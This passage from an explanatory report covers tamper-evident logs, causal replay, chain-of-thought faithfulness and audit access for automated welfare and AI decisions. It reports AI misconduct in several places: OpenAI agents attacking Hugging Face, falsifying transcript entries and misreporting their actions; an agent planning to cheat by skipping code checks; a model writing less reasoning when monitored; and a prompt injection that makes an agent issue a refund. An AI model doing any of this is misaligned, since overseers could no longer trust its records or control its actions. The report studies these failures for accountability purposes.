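None of this helps if only the agency knows the root. Suppose the agency sends the latest root to the tribunal's registry every evening. The 64 characters reveal nothing about any claimant, but if the agency later rewrites earlier entries, its new root won't match the one in the registry. In the toy chain, the registry would have 853, and a log that ended in 902 would not match. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that only a comparison with an outside copy can reveal that an administrator has rewritten its whole chain, and it lets operators export the latest fingerprint for this purpose.

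A deposit protects only the entries the agency logged before making it. With daily deposits, a manager who notices a mistake at noon has until the evening to remove it from the log. Nobody can recover a log from its fingerprint, so if the agency loses the file, the registry can prove that a log existed but not what was in it. To prove the contents, the registry would also have to hold a copy of the entries, perhaps an encrypted one.

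A regulator, a court or a commercial time-stamping service could receive the deposits. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) use a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. They calculate that depositing one fingerprint for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. These figures combine the computing effort of 100 real test transactions with assumed prices, which fluctuate. At one event a second, depositing only once every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of entries unprotected.

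They recommend a blockchain only where the parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party. This could happen when two companies' agents cause damage together and neither company accepts records from the other's servers as evidence. A welfare agency and its claimants already have a tribunal to act as the neutral third party, so paying for a blockchain would be odd.

Certificate Transparency is the largest working example of such a system. When a browser connects to a website, the site proves its identity with a certificate issued by one of many companies. A careless issuer might give a stranger a certificate for somebody else's site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs, where the site's owner can look for any that should not exist. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency systems, Certificate Transparency uses the history tree of Crosby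 and Wallach. The log's operator signs each new root and can prove that the new tree includes everything in the old one. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) credits Certificate Transparency with bringing Merkle-tree logging to internet scale.

Companies have a commercial reason to watch for false certificates, which are public, but welfare decisions are confidential, and hardly anyone would check the fingerprints of the agency's log without being paid to. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undiscovered if nobody examines the log. In their design, whoever submits an event receives the log's new signed fingerprint and immediately passes it to auditors. The claimant is absent when the agency makes the record, but the agency could partly make up for this by printing the latest fingerprint on her decision letter. She wouldn't be able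 to interpret it, but her lawyer could later use it to check whether the records of the match and the approval had changed since the agency wrote to her.

### What tests in 2026 found

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer of protection contributes. They generated an artificial log of 10,000 agent actions, tampered with it at ten positions and ran their checking software. They also recorded a second, conflicting version of events from ten points, to see whether anyone could tell which was the original. The table gives the share of attempts that the software detected.

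| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With outside deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflicting second version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain's 90 per cent reflects a failure at one position, the last entry, which the researchers deliberately included among the ten they tested. In this design, only the following entry contains an entry's fingerprint, so an edit to the last entry goes undetected. The figure therefore does not mean that one edit in ten would escape. The tree detected the edit to the last entry because its root covers that entry too. But its 100 per cent holds only if the original root survives. A keeper who rebuilt the log and the tree together would produce a consistent second version, which only the outside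 deposit exposed.

The software raised no false alarms. These results mostly confirm the mathematical predictions, so they are better evidence that the program works than that it would withstand a determined attacker. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare the blockchain with a cheaper form of deposit.

Recording an event with full protection took a median of 47.6 microseconds. The paper presents this as the added time, but plain logging took 20.3 microseconds in the same test, so the difference is about 27 microseconds. Roughly one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the software was closing a batch and signing its deposit. Storage grew from 272 to 512 bytes per event, mostly because the software recorded more details about each action. The chain and the tree together added only 36 bytes. At 512 bytes per event, a million welfare decisions with six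 events each would fill about 3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Nian and colleagues report a much longer median delay for Aegis, 8.3 milliseconds, but it covers far more work. Aegis extracts the content of each tool call, sends it to a separate service, checks it for signs of danger, applies the organisation's rules and produces a signed, hash-chained record. Of the delays they measured, 95 per cent were at most 14.7 milliseconds and 99 per cent at most 23.1. They acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen the result.

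They do not say how much of the 8.3 milliseconds was spent on signing, but other measurements suggest it was a small part. A prototype in *Proof of Execution* (2026) added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, including 1.1 to decide whether the action was allowed and 0.8 to seal the record. None of these tests shows how the tools would behave with thousands of agents writing at once.

Even a method that takes few resources can leave gaps if the record keeper implements only part of it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record that runs from a model's training data to the handling of incidents. Its most useful feature is that it puts approvals, exceptions to the rules and other human decisions in the same chain as technical events. The chain could then include both a manager's decision to shorten the time for each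 welfare claim and the hurried approvals that followed.

Ojewale and colleagues' design allows for signatures and outside deposits, but the small demonstration program they published uses an unsigned SHA-256 chain. They say that an auditor who recalculates the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the record. This is too optimistic when only the keeper holds the unsigned chain, because the keeper could rebuild it or cut off the end. They describe the added computation as modest but do not measure it, and they have not yet studied whether auditors can use the result.

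### What these methods cannot detect

Protecting a log from alteration does not help with events that were never recorded. If a technician stops the claimant's payment directly in the payment database, the logging software may not record it. Numbering the entries would not reveal the omission, since the software numbers only what it receives. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest that special hardware could one day prove to outsiders that an unmodified program was checking the agent's actions, which would make that program harder to bypass. In the meantime, the agency can do a simpler check by comparing its log with the bank's list of payments.

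False entries cause a different problem, because the protection makes them look more reliable. The agency's software might write "bank statement viewed" whenever the page loads, even if the caseworker is away from the desk. An AI agent might write something false about its own actions, as some of OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face attack. An intruder who takes over the logging machine can add any entry from then on, with a valid signature. In each case the chain would be intact, but the record would be weak evidence of what happened.

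Deleting entries from the end of a log is harder to detect than deleting them from the middle. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, detected changes to an entry's model, time or tool, but not the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. The agency could fix this by depositing the number of entries along with the latest fingerprint. It should also make deposits on a fixed schedule, even on days with no new entries, so that a missing deposit is suspicious. Otherwise it could delay the next deposit until it had altered the log.

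The agency could also maintain two logs, one for the regulator and one for the tribunal, each of which would pass every internal test. Comparing the two would expose the deception, so auditors need to exchange the fingerprints they receive or get them from one public place. If the agency has signed two different fingerprints for the same entry number, those signatures are proof against it because it holds the signing key.

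### Erasing personal data

A permanent record of personal data conflicts with the GDPR's limits on how long such data can be kept, and with people's right, in some cases, to have it erased. If an agency deletes a claimant's entry from a hash chain, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it, so a legitimate deletion looks like tampering.

One solution is to keep personal details in an encrypted file outside the chain and put only their fingerprint, the time and the outcome in the chain. When the agency has to erase the details, it destroys the file or its key. *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted content of old entries, marks them as redacted and records the redaction in the chain. The chain still passes its test, and a later reader can see when somebody erased content. Crosby and Wallach describe a log that deletes entries under an agreed rule and can prove that it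 deleted no others.

Destroying a claimant's key achieves nothing if the agency can calculate it again. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, software calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch, which it calculates from a master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that the agency would have to destroy or replace the batch key. By the same reasoning, it would also have to destroy or replace any master secret that can regenerate the batch key. A separate random key for each claimant would be easier to erase, provided that no backup copy survived.

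The remaining fingerprint may also reveal the original data. A century contains fewer than 37,000 possible dates of birth, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches. The agency can prevent this by mixing a long random number into the text before hashing it, and later destroying that number too. The times and outcomes left in the chain might still identify somebody in a small town. *aiAuthZ* presents erasure and an unbroken history as compatible. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more cautious, saying that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, how the remaining data can be linked to a person, and the retention policy.

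Erasure can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. Once the agency has destroyed the details, the chain still proves that it made a decision about somebody at 10:32, but the claimant can no longer show that the employer's file described another woman. The agency should therefore keep the keys while she can still appeal. A second person should have to approve each destruction, because an agency could otherwise get rid of an embarrassing file and make it look like lawful erasure.

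### Chain of custody

For physical evidence, investigators keep a chain of custody, a document that shows who held each item and when, what they did with it and who they passed it to. The seals and signatures on police interview recordings serve the same purpose. For a digital record, the chain of custody shows facts that hashes don't, such as who could switch off the logging, who held the signing keys and who copied the file.

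If a records officer exported the claimant's entries for the tribunal, the custody record would include the officer's name, the time, the request that led to the export, the range of entries and the fingerprint of the exported file. The tribunal's clerk would recalculate the fingerprint on receipt and sign for the file. If the claimant's lawyer later had a version with a different fingerprint, the parties could find the point at which the copies diverged. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging every access to an export as a new event, which would show who inspected which evidence and when.

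The officer who exports entries from the log can copy each one exactly and still leave out the one that matters, such as a colleague's note that the match was wrong. A Merkle proof for each exported entry shows that it belongs to the log, but not that the officer included everything relevant. The custody record should therefore state how the officer selected the entries, and the tribunal should be able to have someone else repeat the search on the full log.

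A custody record is weaker than a hash where either would work, because it depends on people filling it in honestly and on time. But software cannot determine whether the administrator who held the signing key in March was married to the manager under investigation, so someone has to record who held the key.

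## What a record can and cannot prove

If the fingerprint on the claimant's letter agrees with the welfare log, the tribunal knows that nobody has changed the entries about the match and the approval since the agency wrote to her. It still has to work out what those entries prove, which depends on the claim someone is using them to support.

### Four claims about one decision

| Claim | In the welfare case | What would support it |
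|---|---|---|
| This happened | The system linked the claimant to an entry in the employer's file | An accurate entry from the time |
| This was permitted | The agency's rules allowed it to stop her payment on that basis | The entry, the rule in force that day and the facts on which the rule depends |
| This caused the outcome | Without the match, her payment would have continued | A comparison with what would have happened otherwise |
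| This was the reason | The caseworker approved because she believed the claimant had undeclared wages | Evidence of what the caseworker relied on |

A log works best as evidence that something happened. Solozobov points out that many logs hold enough data to replay a decision but too little to judge whether it was appropriate, for example whether the model suited the task.

The causes of a decision are easy to confuse with the reasons for it. The manager's target probably helped cause the approval, because a caseworker with ten minutes might have noticed the mistaken identity. But the target was nobody's reason for thinking that this claimant had undeclared income. A sincere reason may also make no difference to the outcome. If the claimant had also missed a deadline that was enough to stop her payment, the caseworker's belief about her wages would still explain the approval, but the payment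 would have stopped without it.

### When a record can settle a question of fact

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test for whether a record can support a legal finding. By Janssen's definition, a record answers a question if some procedure, applied to the record alone, gives the correct answer in every case the question covers. No such procedure exists if two histories could leave the same record but the correct answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other.

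He then limits the test to yes-or-no questions about particular events and how they relate to each other. Such a question asks whether an event of some legal category stood in a certain relation to another event. Janssen concludes that the record must therefore classify the events in the legally relevant terms and must also hold the relation on which the answer depends, such as derivation, authority or timing. He applies this to four questions, assuming a bare log that lists only actions, their times and whether the software permitted them:

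- Did protected data leave the organisation's systems? The log shows that an agent sent a file. It would also have to show that the file contained, say, health data and that the address was outside the organisation.
- Could a person have intervened? The log shows when the payment stopped, but not who had the power to prevent this or how many minutes they had to do so.
- Was an agent's delegated authority valid when the agent used it? The log shows the use. The answer depends on when somebody granted the authority, what it covered and whether anyone had withdrawn it by then.
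- Did an information barrier hold? The log shows who read and who wrote, but not whether the writing drew on the reading.

Janssen assumes a log without these details, so its failure is unsurprising. His argument resembles the earlier point that a rule is undecidable when a required field is missing, and he accepts that the argument would be trivial if the records in use already held what he asks for. His examples also fit his criterion loosely, since he adds only classifications for data leaving the organisation and only authority and timing for human intervention. It seems safer to say that a record must contain whichever of the two the answer depends on.

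Even then, the criterion is necessary but not sufficient. A record can contain every classification and relation and still be incomplete, mislabelled or dishonest. The welfare agency could label the employer's entry "verified income" even if nobody had verified it, and a checker would read the label as the agency intended.

### Two permitted acts and a possible breach

An information barrier keeps confidential knowledge of a pending deal away from people who trade. In Janssen's scenario, agent A is allowed to read the files in a deal room, and agent B, in the same organisation, is allowed to write to the trading desk. Suppose A reads about a planned takeover of a shipping company at 9:02, and at 9:40 B advises the traders to buy shares in shipping companies. The access software checks each act separately and flags neither, because A may read the file and B may send the message.

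At least two explanations fit this log. A might have saved a note about the takeover in a shared folder, where B read it. Or B might have relied on a public report about freight prices. The barrier failed in the first case and held in the second, but the log would contain the same two entries either way.

The organisation could add labels that mark the deal room as confidential and the trading desk as a place such information must not reach. It could also add links showing that A wrote the note from the takeover file and that B's message drew on the note. A checker would then follow the links back from the message. If any path ended in the deal room, confidential information had crossed the barrier. The checker would need the links to connect the message to the file, and the labels to know that the file was confidential.

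The bare log is sometimes useful. If B had written at 8:50, before anyone opened the file, the times alone would rule out this leak. Even the enriched record can lose links when an agent summarises a document or when an employee reads one screen and types into another. The checker would then find no path and might wrongly conclude that the barrier had held. Conversely, if the software links each message to everything B had open, it will report a breach even when B ignored the note.

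Under a stricter definition, which computer scientists call noninterference, the barrier holds only if B's messages would have been the same whatever the deal room contained. A log of a single morning cannot establish that, because doing so requires comparing runs with different files.

Janssen plans to test his criterion with three panels of experts judging the same cases. One panel will receive the bare log, another the log with links, and the third the log with links and legal classifications. The experts may answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine". If the panel with the bare log resolves the questions about relations as well as the panel with the full record does, Janssen will consider the criterion false or trivial for this setting. As of the July 2026 version of his paper, which reports no results, he had not yet recruited the experts. For now the criterion is supported only by logic,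 and there is no evidence of how much experienced auditors can infer from a poor log.

### Finding a cause by comparison

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The log makes the step that issued the refund look like the cause, but that step only carried out an earlier decision by the agent.

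Language models are bad at identifying the faulty step in another model's transcript. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best methods found it about 14 per cent of the time. Mahale is wary of that figure because it averages four test settings.

Saying that the hidden instruction caused the refund means that the refund would have been less likely without it. The log shows only what happened when the agent received the instruction, so somebody has to test what happens without it. Such a test is easy for software that applies fixed rules, since the same rules and inputs always give the same result. The welfare agency could enter the claimant's correct date of birth and see whether the match disappears.

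An AI agent may act differently each time it runs, so Shah's program repeatedly reruns the agent from a chosen step, keeping everything before that step unchanged, and counts how often the bad outcome returns. The program can also change what the agent read or replace the model.

Repeating an early step also repeats everything after it. In Mahale's simulated four-step chain, described at the start, the irrelevant first step gets exactly the same score as the decisive retrieval, because starting again from the first step also redraws the retrieval. Both rules that Mahale compared avoid this problem. Shah's rule picks the step at which the outcome became inevitable. Mahale's own rule keeps later chance events fixed and gives the irrelevant steps a score of zero.

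But a zero does not prove that a step was irrelevant. In the runs where the tool call passes on the opposite of the retrieved value, changing the retrieval affects the outcome both directly and through the tool call, but the two effects cancel out exactly, so the measured effect is zero. A step also scores zero if the model takes the same action every time it repeats the step, however harmful that action is. A zero from a single run is therefore not enough to clear a company's software of blame.

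Sometimes two errors cause harm only together. Suppose a payment is wrongly stopped only if the matching step makes a false match and an automatic date-of-birth check fails to catch it. When the case is rerun, each step goes wrong 30 per cent of the time, independently of the other. If the investigator keeps both errors in place, the payment stops every time. If she keeps one and reruns the other step, it stops in 30 per cent of repeats, and if she reruns both steps, it stops in 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). Correcting either error would have helped greatly, so testing them one at a time would make each look almost wholly responsible.

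The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the effect between them. Adding the matching error first raises the chance of harm from 0.09 to 0.30, a difference of 0.21. Adding it second raises the chance from 0.30 to 1, a difference of 0.70. The average is

$$\frac{0.21 + 0.70}{2} = 0.455$$

The failed check gets the same share, and the two add up to 0.91, the whole difference between 0.09 and 1. Shah's program came close to this split in an artificial case with the same correct total, assigning 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and almost nothing to a third. These shares measure a statistical effect rather than blame, and a tribunal might well think that a check designed to catch wrong matches had the greater duty.

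Repeating the steps of a run can only find causes within that run. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also looks for causes in how developers built the system and in the conditions it worked under, such as its tools and instructions. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made a model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes to its training, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused this. Nobody could have learned that from the transcript of one conversation.

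### When the same input gives different outputs

A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt even when its operator tries to prevent it. Mahale cites a 2025 measurement by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times at the setting meant to remove randomness. It produced 80 different texts, which first diverged at the 103rd token. The texts differed because the server's changing workload affected how it grouped calculations. With software that removed this effect, all 1,000 texts were identical.

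An agency that rents its model from a supplier usually can't control the server. According to Shah, a model can repeat a run exactly if it runs alone on the agency's own machine with a fixed starting point for its random choices. Even then, a change of processor or software version may prevent an exact repeat.

The agency can still compare many repeats. Suppose it runs the claimant's case 200 times with the employer's entry and 200 times without it. If the system proposes stopping the payment 184 times with the entry and 6 times without it, the entry almost certainly made the difference. If the figures are 120 and 104, the system often proposes stopping the payment for some other reason, and the tribunal can't tell whether the entry mattered on the day in question. Because repeats show only how the system tends to behave, the original log is still needed to show what it did that day.

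The repeats must not stop 400 more payments. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason, and his method does not cover tools that act on the outside world. Mahale wants each tool documented as safe or unsafe to run again, and wants the investigator to record every step that the replay software does not repeat. Otherwise a reader might mistake a partial repeat for a complete one.

### Written reasoning as evidence of reasons

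Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because this text looks like a statement of the model's reasons, a tribunal might too readily treat it as proof that a decision was improper or proper.

In 2025, Anthropic tested how reliably a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions and added six kinds of hint that pointed to an answer, including a suggestion from the user, a visual pattern and information that the model should not have used. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not necessarily more complete.

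Young (2026) reports these figures in *Lie to Me*. He repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models, and a model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates depend partly on how the cases are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

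Young also searched for keywords indicating that a model had acknowledged a hint. They appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He suspects that models suppress the acknowledgement, although final answers are also shorter and leave out a lot. Either way, an agency that keeps only the final answer loses most of these disclosures.

A supplier can't reliably find out what influenced a decision by questioning the model later. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted sentences into a model's reasoning. The insertions reliably changed the answers, but when researchers asked about the changes, the models' replies rarely mentioned the insertions. DeepSeek-R1's replies mentioned an extreme insertion in 5.1 per cent of cases and a plausible one in 35.3 per cent. A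 supplier that asks its model to explain a decision from last year may therefore get a fluent reply that omits the real influence.

Commercial models have the same weakness on medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), three of them followed hints towards a wrong answer in 74 to 85 per cent of cases. Claude acknowledged the hint about half the time, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

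All these experiments plant something misleading and see whether the model admits to using it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask whether explanations are useful in more ordinary cases. Their idea is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They showed other models a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question, and had them guess its next answer with and without its explanation. If $A_0$ is the share of correct guesses without the explanation and $A_1$ the share with it, then

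$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

An explanation that raises correct guesses from 70 to 79 per cent removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by another model, even a stronger one. The results were in the same direction when the researchers used the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predicting models.

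These results justify keeping a record of the reasoning, but not believing all of it. If the welfare system's reasoning included a passage noting that the dates of birth differed, and the system then ignored this, the tribunal could check that passage against the file. But the lack of any mention of the claimant's surname is poor evidence that it played no part in the decision.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) quotes him as saying that a lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly hampered the inquiry. Ezell and colleagues mention a test in which another OpenAI agent's chain of thought openly set out a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. They warn that developers who penalise such thoughts during training may teach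 a model to hide them and keep cheating. A supplier that trains its model to write presentable reasons could destroy evidence in the same way.

The reasoning of newer models may be weaker evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways it can mislead, and no single test detects all three. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. It may need to write in order to calculate, even though the words do not describe the calculation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words.

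OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that Astra could complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. In one test, Astra wrote less when told that someone was monitoring its reasoning, so keeping a record may change what goes into it. OpenAI adds that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it has found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. It has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading such monitoring in some tests (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

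### Why one file cannot show unfair treatment of a group

Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Anyone who read only the first answer would have seen a consistent principle unrelated to gender.

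This pair of answers does not prove a general bias. The researchers took only one answer to each version, so chance may have contributed, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in much the same way. In their income-prediction test, changing a person's sex, race or age was no more likely than other changes to expose a misleading explanation. The example does show why a reviewer needs a second case for comparison.

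Janssen excludes fairness from his criterion for a similar reason. Fairness is a property of many decisions together rather than of one event. Suppose the welfare system compares 20,000 claimants with employers' files, and the agency later checks every match by hand. Of these claimants, 2,000 have names transliterated from another alphabet.

| Claimants | Number compared | Wrong matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
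| With transliterated names | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| All others | 18,000 | 90 | 0.5% |
| Total | 20,000 | 150 | 0.75% |

Each of the 150 files records a wrong match, but neither a single file nor the overall rate shows that people with transliterated names were six times as likely to be wrongly matched. To calculate a rate for each group, the agency needs comparable records of all 20,000 claimants, including those whose payments continued, and a way to tell which group each claimant belongs to. Group data may be sensitive, so the agency could keep it in a separate file and link it to the records only for such checks.

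The figures also do not show the cause. People with transliterated names might more often work for employers who keep careless records, in which case the errors would be in the employers' files. The agency could test this by comparing claimants with and without transliterated names in the same employer's file.

The figures also can't show what happened to one person. If the lower rate had applied to the claimants with transliterated names, about 10 of them would still have had a wrong match. The higher rate therefore accounts for roughly 50 of the 60 cases, but nobody can tell from the totals whether a particular woman's case is one of those 50. Rerunning her match with another spelling of her name would be better evidence for her appeal.

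The error count depends on how the agency learned which matches were wrong. If it had counted only successful appeals, it would have missed people who were wrongly matched but never appealed. People who struggle with the language of the decision letter may be less likely to appeal, so the software would seem to treat them more fairly than it does.

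## Who may inspect a record, and on what terms

Somebody has to compare the records of all 20,000 claimants to discover that the matching software fails six times as often on those with transliterated names. Claimants are not allowed to read each other's files, and the agency might not want to check. An outsider could make the comparison, but somebody would have to decide which files the outsider sees, what the agency may black out and who may publish the result.

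### Five kinds of access

The table gives typical terms for five groups. Laws and contracts vary them a good deal.

| Who inspects | What they see | Who selects it | Who may redact it | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Judgments, published reports, statistics | Court or keeper | Court or keeper | Anyone |
| The subject | Data about her and the reasons for the decision | Keeper | Keeper, subject to review by a court | The subject, as far as her own data go |
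| Regulator | Documents and logs that it demands | Regulator, from what the keeper has kept | Regulator, before it publishes | Regulator, within its duty of secrecy |
| Appointed auditor | Whatever the law or the contract opens | Auditor and keeper together | Keeper, before publication | Usually the keeper |
| Independent researcher | Whatever the keeper or a regulator grants | Keeper or regulator | Usually the keeper | Researcher, on agreed terms |

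The subject of a record needs access mainly to challenge the decision. The other groups can look for faults that no single file would reveal, but only if they see the right files. The agency could give a researcher 500 genuine records, all of correct matches, and the researcher would conclude that the software worked well.

The law can take some of this choice away from the keeper. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The platform picks the auditor, but it may not pick a firm that sold it other services connected with the audited matters in the previous twelve months. It must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The platform may cut confidential passages from the published report, but regulators receive the full text, with reasons for the cuts.

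Article 40 of the same Act similarly lets a national regulator decide whether a researcher may have a large platform's data to study certain serious risks. The platform can object that the request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the regulator makes the final decision. The researcher must be independent of commercial interests and must commit to publishing the results free of charge.

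### Open justice and its limits

Courts let people outside a case see its records for reasons beyond fairness to the parties. In *Cape v Dring* (2019), a forum of groups supporting asbestos victims asked to see the papers from a trial that the parties had settled before judgment. The UK Supreme Court said open justice serves to let the public scrutinise how courts decide cases, and to help people understand how the system works and why judges decide as they do. It added that spectators can no longer follow many trials by listening, because so much of the evidence and argument is now in writing. Non-parties still have no automatic right to the papers. They must explain why they want them and how access would serve open justice, and the court weighs this against the harm disclosure might do.

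The point about written evidence applies even more to software. A researcher who sat beside the caseworker for a day would see her click "approve" a few hundred times and learn almost nothing about how the system matches names.

Privacy is the best reason for keeping most welfare files closed. Courts accept that a public trial will expose some of people's lives, but somebody who claims a benefit has not gone to court. Records can also be opened in part. In US federal civil cases, people who file papers normally shorten social security numbers to the last four digits and identify children only by their initials. The agency could publish its manual, its test results and its error rates for each group without publishing any individual claims.

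Trade secrets are a weaker ground for refusing access, because the keeper may want to hide the same method that the subject needs to check. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a firm claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much of it the person may see.

Security can justify delaying publication more easily than withholding information permanently. If the agency published the exact point at which a mismatch triggers an inquiry, some claimants might stay just below it. A description of a flaw in an AI company's defences could help an attacker until the company fixes the flaw. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix what they find before they publish.

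All three grounds can also be used to hide embarrassment, and an outsider who sees only the redacted version cannot tell whether they have been. It helps if someone independent reads the full text and tells the public whether the redactions matter. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, did this in early 2026 with Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic shared the unredacted report, and METR (2026) published a review of both the argument and the redactions. An evaluator has to guard such material to be trusted with it. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public information to information withheld from most of its own staff.

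### Publishing every decision

The Digital Services Act also normally requires a platform to give users a statement of reasons when it removes their post or suspends their account. Since September 2023, large platforms have had to send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission runs. An entry gives the kind of restriction, the legal or contractual ground for it, and whether software detected the content or made the decision, but it does not include the post.

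Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), analysed all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They compared the entries with the platforms' own transparency reports and found a considerable share of the data inconsistent. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. The platforms had only partly followed the database's structure, in part because it did not fit what they had to report. Kaushal and colleagues, in *Automated Transparency* (2024), examined 131 million entries from November 2023. They found that transparency had improved somewhat, but that the form leaves platforms a great deal of discretion over what they disclose.

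Both studies cover only the first few months, so they provide little evidence about the quality of later entries. However good the entries are, nobody can judge whether the platform was right to remove a post without seeing it. Trujillo and colleagues found contradictions by comparing the entries with another source, but they could not check any of the decisions.

A public database of welfare decisions would have the same limit. Outsiders might learn from it that one office stops three times as many payments as its neighbours, or that most approvals take less than a minute. They could not learn that the system had confused two women with the same name, because an entry detailed enough to show this would expose both women. Publication can help outsiders see where to look, but somebody with access to the files then has to examine a sample of them.

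### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face led to an unusually well-documented test of access. OpenAI invited three outsiders to study what its agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research. They were observers rather than reviewers because they had no power to decide anything. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their working conditions in as much detail as the attack.

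On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did this change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of the cybersecurity test contribute to their behaviour?

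OpenAI asked for the question about the test and set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. But by its own account, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept compromising its systems after 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well the company had conducted its own investigation.

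OpenAI planned a visit of two days. It became six days on site, because the material kept turning out to be incomplete.

| Visit | What OpenAI supplied | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then some 200 more; 1.2 million message-board entries, late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | More time with the same material, and answers about how OpenAI had assembled it | The main kinds of message; signs that the transcripts covered a minority of the activity |
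| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for any agent that had used the board | The course of events, and a test of completeness |

OpenAI had assembled the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. It later repeated the investigators' check and found that these transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. On 3 August, the investigators had asked for broader data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI at first chose the second option, which was quicker. If the inquiry had ended after the two planned days, its report would have been based on transcripts that left out most of the relevant activity. The investigators learned only during their 15–16 August visit that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries.

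The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Most of the 1.2 million board entries were fragments of files. Once reassembled, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

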